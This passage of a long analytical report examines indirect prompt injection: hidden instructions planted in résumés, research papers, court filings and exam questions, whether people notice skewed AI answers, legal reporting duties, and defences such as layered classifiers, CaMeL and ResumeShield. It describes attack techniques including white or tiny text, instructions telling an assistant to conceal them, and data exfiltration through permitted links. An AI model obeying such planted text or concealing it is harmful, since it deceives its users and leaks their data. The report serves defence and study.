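One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin answers that a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, which would expose the use of AI without helping the author. All 18 papers contained instructions meant to benefit their authors. The same objection applies to the Connecticut plaintiff's audit, which did not require asking for a favourable ruling.

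Lin calls the count a lower bound. An author could hide text in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The search could find only hidden text that remained in the posted paper and used a familiar phrase. It found nothing on four other servers for unreviewed papers, and a Google Scholar search found nothing in published papers, but both would have missed unfamiliar wording.

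### The clumsy cases are the known ones

Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026, Ya'el Courtney, a researcher at Stanford, found hidden instructions in several résumés while reading applications for a laboratory job. Some told the AI system not to reveal that the instruction existed.

| Case | Who found it | What gave it away | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in hireEZ's résumés | Zhang and colleagues | Type too small or too faint to read | Almost seven years for the oldest résumés |
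| Instructions in research papers | Reporters at Nikkei Asia | Hidden text in public files | At least six months for one paper |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Microsoft | An instruction in the web address | Unknown |
| Petition in Pará | The court's AI system | A hidden instruction | Not reported |
| Document in Bahia | The court's AI system | A hidden instruction | Not reported |
| Applications for a laboratory job | The researcher who was hiring | White text in 2.25-point type | Not reported |
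| Filings in Connecticut | The judge or court staff | Extra white space | A week at most |

In every case in the table, discovery began with the planted text rather than with someone tracing a strange recommendation back to a document. This may be because such recommendations are rare, or because few people recognise them.

Like the web scans, the table overrepresents clumsy attempts, because it includes only cases that left evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are clumsy and 80 are careful, and people find half of the clumsy ones and one in 40 of the careful ones. They would know of ten clumsy attempts and two careful ones, so clumsy attempts would make up about 83% of known attempts but only 20% of all attempts.

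### Whether people notice an odd answer

An informal classroom test offers some evidence on whether people notice a change in what an AI system wrote. Jason Gibson, who teaches history at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, gave 35 students a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution. He included an instruction in white type to use the word "Madagascar" somewhere in the answer where it made no sense. A student who copied the question into a chatbot would copy this instruction too. The word appeared in 32 of the 35 answers, according to SuperTalk's *Alcorn State professor uses hidden method to catch 32 students using AI*.

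Gibson concluded that the students had not reread their answers. At most three students could have received the word from a chatbot and removed it, so if all 32 answers came from chatbots, at least nine in ten students who received the word missed it or left it in. However, HBCU Gameday's *At Alcorn State, AI isn't the enemy, students misusing it is* (2026) reports that Gibson raised one student's grade after the student explained that her device was in dark mode. According to the article, this kept the hidden text from appearing, but white type normally becomes readable on a dark background, so the student may have seen the instruction and followed it as part of the question.

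The test has other limits. According to Dagens' *Professor’s secret AI trap catches 32 students*, the word doesn't show which chatbot a student used or whether it wrote the whole answer, and nobody has independently checked the students' files. Students rushing to finish an assignment also have less reason to read carefully than a purchasing officer about to spend a hospital's money. But the ICML reviewers who pasted telltale phrases into their reports were specialists, and they also missed the effects of the hidden instructions.

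A less absurd change is harder to spot. In *I Set A Trap To Catch My Students Cheating With AI*, Will Teague describes hiding an instruction to write from a Marxist perspective in an assignment about a rebellion of enslaved people in 1800. Teague identified 33 of 122 papers this way. At least eight students came to dispute the accusation, but none could explain what Marxism was, so they could not have recognised the planted idea as out of place. A buyer who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar machine would have similar trouble spotting a planted claim.

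Teague's hidden instruction also missed some students who had used AI. Another 14 admitted it when he gave the class a chance to confess, so the instruction had exposed 33 of the 47 known users, or 70 per cent. The absence of a planted marker therefore does not prove that nobody used AI.

In the second informal test, described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, James Howard (2026) examined the AI systems' output. He prepared two algebra quizzes that looked identical when displayed, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second file also contained text that software could extract but a reader could not see, including a sixth problem, requests for the AI system to identify itself and provide a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from the film *The Shining*. Howard gave each file to the assistants Claude and Codex and asked for a complete answer sheet.

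Both assistants correctly solved the invisible problem, which looked like part of the quiz. The other hidden requests were easier to recognize as instructions. Neither assistant produced the film phrase or the signature, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity. Both answer sheets mentioned that the sixth problem was in the file's text but not on the page, so a teacher who read them would have learned of the hidden text.

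This is a better outcome than in the experiment by Wanjura and colleagues, where the leading models' output rarely mentioned hidden instructions. But Howard ran each quiz only once with each assistant, and says the results can't give a failure rate. Even if an assistant added such a problem only 22 per cent of the time, two out of two would still do so about one time in 20. An extra numbered problem is also easier to flag than a sentence that biases a comparison.

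### How often people check

Surveys disagree about how often people check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported checking somewhat more often, with an average slightly above the middle of the scale. About 39 per cent said that a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are.

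Some users also check AI output only when something seems wrong. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) looks things up "if something seems off". Another said that having to check seemed to defeat the purpose of AI. Someone with this habit would probably catch "Madagascar" but not a supplier's claim that a scanner needs servicing every two years.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* also offers some evidence from how users behaved in conversations with its assistant Claude, nearly 10,000 of them from January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less*. When Claude produced a document, program or similar product, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share in which they pointed out missing context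 was 5.2 points lower. Users may think a finished-looking report needs less checking, although they might also have checked it outside the conversation, where Anthropic could not observe them.

Giving people fact-checking tools helps less than one might expect. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 per cent of participants used at least one such tool, but some still accepted wrong answers. Some asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. Visiting more non-AI websites was not associated with more accurate answers. The researchers attributed this partly to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one hears.

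Most of this research concerns mistakes that a model makes by itself, and the usual remedy is to compare the answer with its source. This catches a figure the model invented but not one that someone planted in the source. A buyer who opens the brochure to verify the two-year service interval will find it there and may trust the answer more.

Warnings do not make people reliable at spotting manipulation either. *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged doctors' notes after being told that AI tools might have altered some of them. They accepted 64.1 per cent of the altered notes as genuine, and only 45.1 per cent of the notes they flagged had been altered. The participants were judging documents rather than an assistant's answers, but they had a clear warning, which the victim of a quiet incident would not have.

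A better-timed warning might do more. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, put 303 people through scenarios in which a compromised AI agent deceived its user, in settings such as health care, software development and personnel work. They concluded that an effective warning interrupts the work and makes checking easy. The hospital would come closer to this with a notice beside the ranking that one proposal contains text not visible on the page, and a link to that text, than with a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

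### Estimating the cases nobody found

An organisation can estimate how many cases it has missed by planting harmless test documents and counting how many its staff notice. In an invented example, a company plants 50 and staff report 12, or 24 per cent. Over the same period, staff discover six real cases. If they notice real cases at the same rate, there were about 25 in total (6 / 0.24), so about 19 remain undiscovered.

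The 24 per cent comes from only 50 test documents, so the true rate could reasonably lie between about 14 and 37 per cent, which would put the total anywhere from 16 to 42. The full range is wider because chance also affects how many of the real cases staff found.

The larger problem is the assumption that staff notice real cases as often as planted ones. If they notice real cases half as often, the total is 50 rather than 25. This could easily happen if staff know that a test is under way and read more carefully, or if the security team plants white text while real outsiders make false claims in ordinary type. In the second situation, the company would have an estimate for white text but know nothing about false claims. The estimate can also be too high. If the test documents are subtler than most real ones, and staff notice 48 per cent of real cases, the total is only 12 or 13.

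The same arithmetic is useful to a company that has found no real cases, although dividing zero by 0.24 to get zero doesn't show that none occurred. If 11 real cases had occurred, staff would have had about a 5 per cent chance (0.76¹¹) of missing them all. Finding none is therefore decent evidence against more than about ten cases of the kind tested, but it can't rule out five.

Organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS conference hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports complaints that such traps erode trust. A company that runs similar tests can reduce this problem by telling staff about them without saying when they will happen, and by not punishing those who miss one. Each test document also needs a recorded owner and a removal date, or it may influence a real decision.

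### What customers and the public learn

A customer may also learn of a problem from the company that makes the assistant. The usual public notice of a software flaw is an entry in a shared catalogue of known flaws, identified by a CVE number. EchoLeak received a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue these numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not have to act.

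Software makers can fix less severe flaws without telling customers. Zack Korman, who reported the fault that left file accesses out of Copilot's logs, wrote in August 2025 that Microsoft did not plan to issue an identifier for it or inform customers. An investigator who later relies on logs from before the fix needs that notice, although a maker can reasonably argue that someone deciding what to install does not need it once the flaw is fixed for everyone.

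Public incident databases do not fill the gap, because they depend on what somebody has already made public. The OECD's monitor, for example, draws on news reports. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) covers the Connecticut case, although according to its summary the court doesn't use AI. The OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026) covers Gibson's midterm, and treats the students' use of AI as the misconduct and the hidden instruction as the means of exposing it. The OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) covers the Brazilian case.

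Searching the monitor for hidden instructions can therefore return failed attempts, a classroom trap and a flaw that researchers demonstrated, as with GeminiJack. These entries show what people have tried, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how many organisations outsiders have harmed, because reporters can't cover a skewed decision that a company never discovers or keeps quiet about.

### When the law requires a report

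Legal duties to report an incident mostly depend on the kind of data or harm involved, not on whether someone manipulated an AI system.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers security breaches that lead to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. A flaw that could have exposed data is not by itself a breach. Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the people affected as well. A supplier that processes the data on a customer's behalf, as Microsoft often does, must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay after learning of it.

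Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and the most widespread harm.

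The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, some of them to December 2027. It also proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. An organisation therefore needs to check which version of each law is in force when an incident occurs.

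In the United States, the breach notification rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It covers cases where someone improperly accesses, uses or discloses patient information that has not been made unreadable, for instance by encryption. Unless a hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised, it must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also inform the federal health department, within the same 60 days if the breach affects 500 people or more.

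Applied to the hospital's purchase of scanners, with the third column added for comparison, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| Rule | The firm comes first because of hidden text | A rival's price leaks | Patients' records leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No duty; no personal data has leaked or changed | Usually no duty, since a company's price is not personal data | Report, unless a risk to the patients is unlikely |
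| AI Act | No duty; ranking suppliers is not in itself a high-risk use | The same | Only if a high-risk system was involved and the leak counts as a serious incident |
| HIPAA, for a US hospital | No duty; no patient information was involved | The same | Tell the patients, unless compromise is improbable |

The hospital might still owe the rival an explanation under a confidentiality agreement or public tender rules. The skewed ranking is less likely to create even that duty, because the hospital may not be able to tell whether the hidden text changed the result.

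Some cases of skewed advice come closer to requiring a report. The AI Act lists systems that filter job applications among its high-risk uses. An applicant who loses an interview to someone who hid text in their application has been treated unfairly, but this alone probably does not infringe a law protecting fundamental rights. Discrimination on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin would make a stronger case. If a planted instruction misled a high-risk medical system and a patient suffered serious harm, the provider would have to report it. Memory poisoning could arguably count as an unauthorised alteration of personal data under the GDPR, since it attributes a false preference to a named person. The risk to the finance chief might be too small to require a report, but the GDPR requires organisations to keep an internal record even of breaches they need not report.

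The deadlines also depend on discovery. The GDPR's 72 hours begin when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so they never begin if nobody notices the theft. HIPAA is stricter because it treats a breach as discovered on the day the hospital would have known of it with reasonable diligence. A US hospital that ignored obvious signs of a leak could therefore miss the deadline without ever learning of the breach.

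## Whether to rely on detection or to limit what the assistant can do

Because an organisation may never discover a quiet incident, it has more reason to prevent one. Security engineers disagree about how to do this. Some put many safeguards around a capable assistant, hoping each catches some of what the others miss. Others assume that some planted text will always get through, so they limit what the assistant can do after reading it.

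### Many layers, updated continually

Google takes the first approach with Gemini in Workspace, its office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers it rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, and software generates variants of it. Google uses the variants to retrain its classifiers, improve the instructions for the language models that serve as defences, and train Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions.

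Some of Google's layers of defence do not depend on a model's judgement. The assistant asks the user to confirm certain actions, software cleans web addresses, and fixed rules limit which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Staff can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model, so they use the rules against newly reported attacks. Google tests an improvement by simulating attacks, with and without it, on products such as Gmail and Docs.

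Relying on detection keeps the assistant's features. It can protect the assistant's advice as well as secrets, since a filter that removes a supplier's hidden text stops that text from influencing how the assistant ranks suppliers. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. That estimate fits an attacker who tries things at random better than one who studies each layer. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak got past a classifier, a link filter and a list of permitted domains. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates.

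Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code, its programming assistant, whose auto mode decides which actions to block instead of asking the user to approve each one. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison relays that a company hired by Anthropic made 720 attack attempts in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and that none succeeded against three Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4 per cent. But with only 72 scenarios, up to about 4 per cent of such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack disguised as a routine installation step.

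Anthropic's figures also cast doubt on user confirmation as a layer of defence. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of participants refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

### Removing one of three conditions

Willison considers a filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the other 5 per cent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant: it can read private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions blocks this kind of leak.

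In the hospital example, the assistant met all three conditions. It needed both the sealed prices and the proposals to make the comparison the purchasing officer wanted. Little would be lost if it could not send letters, because the officer could send them instead. But the officer would have to read each draft first, or the rival's price could still go out.

Willison also thinks the assistant's ability to send data out is the easiest condition to remove. OpenAI built a ChatGPT setting on this idea and began offering it to individual users in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off its research agent, agent mode and file downloads. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the setting as unnecessary for most users. Data may still leak through connected apps, and a company's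 administrators have to decide for themselves which apps to allow.

It is hard to block every route by which data can leave. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data through services that Microsoft had put on its permitted list. In July 2026 Willison described a similar gap in Claude. Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site on which the sequence of links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

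Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also prioritizes limiting what the assistant can do. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, but the centre's David C considers the comparison dangerous because engineers who know the older attack may expect an equally complete fix. David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. Under that assumption, the most important safeguards are fixed rules outside the model that limit its actions.

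One such rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an assistant reading a bidder's proposal could not open a rival's prices. Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent the assistant from comparing bidders' proposals in one task.

David C also recommends other defences, such as marking outside text and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

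### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an assistant keep all three conditions but controls how data moves between them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to send the date of a site visit to a firm's contact person, whose address is in the firm's proposal.

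1. A planning model receives the officer's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the proposal. It writes a short program to open the proposal, find the address and send the date.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the proposal to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
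4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its labels, so the address keeps a label showing that it came from the proposal.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the organisation's policies. It can allow the email, refuse it or ask the officer.

Hidden text in the proposal cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing that text. The text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison's earlier two-model design had this weakness, and CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to fix it.

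CaMeL could also have kept the rival's price out of the letter if the hospital had a policy against sending one bidder's data to another. But if the model had read all three proposals before writing a letter, the restrictions on all three would apply to that letter, even if it mentioned no price. The interpreter would block harmless letters too, unless the program drafted each letter from its recipient's proposal alone.

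### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat software. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks. Later tests confirm the protection but mostly find a much larger drop in completed tasks. These tests include *SecureClaw* (2026); *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026); *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly generated attacks; and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems of several cooperating agents.

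| Test | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | Not given | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 15 mostly small models | 16.7% | 0.1% | 24.9%, compared with 59.4% without it |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without it, on a separate benchmark |

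Part of the performance loss comes from weak planning models. With one small model, CaMeL's program failed to run in 68 per cent of cases. The two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost only 13.4 points on average. These models also had the least to gain from CaMeL, because without it the attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that better attacks might succeed.

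Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured the smaller drop in completed tasks with CaMeL's security policies switched off. Hidden text still could not add steps to an agent's program, but nothing checked where data went. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar drop for another system that plans before it reads. Adding rules on data flow cut completed tasks from 53 to 29 per cent, while successful attacks fell only from 0.4 per cent to zero. Those rules add little protection against the benchmark's attacks, but the hospital would need them to keep a rival's price out of a letter.

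Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, as Willison notes, and warns that users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything. Letting the assistant's own model write the policies isn't safe. Xu, Liu and Nakayama tested Progent, which does this, and attacks succeeded with 14 of the 15 models.

Later work has found gaps in CaMeL and closed some of them. Garby and colleagues showed that its labels can miss information revealed by a step the program skips, and built an alternative based on machine-checked proofs. Their system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one agent can pass outside text to another as if it were a trusted request, even if CaMeL protects both. They added a separate channel for data, which stopped the remaining attacks with a further loss of 3.2 points.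 CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a program against certain rules before it runs, so the planning model can repair it.

Detection can also stop an assistant from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a trained classifier, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The classifier stopped all the standard attacks but cut completed tasks from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. *NOMOS* (2026) compares a fixed gate on actions with repeating the user's request to the model. Repeating the request had almost no effect on ordinary tasks, but about a third of attacks succeeded. With the gate, no attack reached its goal, but completion of ordinary tasks fell by 8.3 points.

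Whether a restriction is worth the lost tasks depends on how often attacks arrive. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the detector PromptArmor let 7.5 per cent of attacks succeed, while the assistant still completed 90 per cent of its tasks. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 tasks a year, 20 of them involve an attack, and the same rates apply. With PromptArmor, it would complete 90,000 tasks and suffer 1.5 successful attacks on average. With CaMeL, which limits what the assistant can do, it would complete 27,500 and suffer 0.5. Choosing CaMeL would mean completing 62,500 fewer tasks to prevent one successful attack, which makes sense only if that attack would be extremely harmful.

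The case for restriction is stronger if attackers adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences inside the model's text stream from near zero to over 90 per cent. Against one system that checks actions from outside, the rate stayed low, at 2.6 per cent, though this was a small preliminary test. An organisation can limit restriction to tasks that meet all three of Willison's conditions.

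### A design for screening résumés

*ResumeShield* combines filters with an attempt to separate documents from instructions. Its first stage keeps only the text that a browser would display. The second removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets. The third deletes phrases that resemble instructions to the AI system. The fourth puts what remains in a marked block. Under the employer's standing instructions, the model must treat this block as data and not obey it.

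The test used 104 invented résumés, of which 72 contained planted instructions. The accompanying detector found 68 of the 72 and flagged none of the 32 clean résumés. With so few clean résumés, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 9 per cent. An attack counted as successful if the screening program followed the planted instructions, or if the résumé scored clearly better than the same résumé without them.

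| Safeguards in use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting instruction-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Keeping only displayed text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Marked block only | 0% |
| All four stages | 0% |

The zeros don't show how a real model would behave, because the screening program was a simulation written to obey instructions outside the marked block and ignore those inside it. *ResumeShield* acknowledges that a real model would respect the block only partly, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's tests of labels also suggest this. In practice the marked block is another layer that depends on the model respecting it, whereas CaMeL's planning model never sees the document.

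ResumeShield's first stage, which removes text that isn't displayed, is more promising for real applications. It gets rid of hidden commands and hidden lists of skills, which were more common than commands in hireEZ's résumés. However, ResumeShield doesn't yet handle PDFs, and it doesn't remove false claims in visible text.

### Secrets protected, advice still skewed

If the hospital's assistant could not send anything, it could not leak the rival's price, but it could still rank the dishonest firm first. OpenAI says that even in Lockdown Mode, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could cause an incorrect answer. CaMeL has the same limit because its quarantined model would read the invented references and could produce a slanted ranking. The interpreter would deliver that ranking to the officer because the officer is allowed to read it.

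The benchmarks can hide this problem. CapLite, which Xu, Liu and Nakayama designed, allows an action only if the user's request states whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against it. But that count excludes the one attack goal in AgentDojo that only requires adding a sentence to the final answer. CapLite is not designed to prevent that kind of attack.

False content can also influence actions within an approved plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Hidden text could not add steps, but a misleading image on a web page could make the agent choose the wrong branch of its plan. A purchasing program with the instruction "invite the highest-ranked firm" has the same weakness.

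### Safeguards for decisions

Four other safeguards address the decision itself.

The first is visible provenance, which means the assistant can show which document each claim came from. The search software should produce the list of sources, because in EchoLeak, text planted in an email made Copilot leave that email out of its sources. The evidence that such a list would help is indirect, because Li, Dai and colleagues tested warnings about a deceptive agent, not about the sources of an answer.

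Checking a document against independent sources has somewhat better support. In Zscaler's test, no model fell for the fake cryptocurrency site once it had the genuine one for comparison. A second model that reads the same document is not an independent source. Foerster and colleagues used a second model to check what the first had seen, and found that an altered image could mislead the first model and still pass the second model's check.

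The hospital can also repeat the decision without the suspect text. In one test, removing the passages identified by the tracing method AttnTrace stopped the attacks on GPT-5. To check for hidden text, the hospital could routinely rank the proposals twice, once from the extracted text and once from only what is visible on the page. Different rankings would be a reason to look closer, though the hospital would need several runs to rule out chance. Repeating the decision is less useful against a visible false claim, because removing an honest supplier's whole brochure would also change the ranking, so the change alone would not show which supplier had lied.

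The fourth safeguard is for a person to read the original document. In the Connecticut case, this kept the hidden instructions from affecting the ruling, but that is only one case, and a reader can still believe a false claim in visible text. Reading the original is also different from clicking to approve an assistant's action, which few of Anthropic's participants did carefully. An officer can read three proposals, but an employer with thousands of résumés might read only the shortlist and a random sample of the rejected ones, and so would miss most of the applicants whom a manipulated ranking had pushed below the cutoff.

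None of these tests measured whether a safeguard led real buyers or recruiters to better decisions.

### Where the two approaches meet

The two groups agree more than their arguments suggest. Neither claims a complete solution, and the CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is not solved. Google's layers include fixed restrictions, and David C recommends hardening and monitoring as well as restriction. Reddy and Gujral recommend both approaches after studying EchoLeak, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents CaMeL as a complement to existing defences. Google employees also helped write a paper, discussed in Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), that proposes preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

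The two sides disagree about what to do when a useful feature creates a risk that filters reduce but do not remove. Supporters of layered defence would keep the feature. To justify that, they would have to show that outside attackers fail in nearly every scenario, even when they know the defences and can practise against them. The tests would have to use ordinary office mail and files and report the rate of false alarms. Google runs before-and-after simulations that could supply part of this evidence, but it has not published the results.

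Supporters of restriction would have to show that a strong model can do most of an office's ordinary work with the data-flow policies switched on, without making so many approval requests that people stop reading them. They would also have to show that an organisation without specialist staff can keep the policies up to date.

Tests of either approach would have to count changed decisions as well as stolen data and unauthorised actions. ResumeShield's comparison of each résumé with and without the planted text is a suitable way to measure changed decisions, but it needs to be run with real models, real documents and the people who make the final choice.
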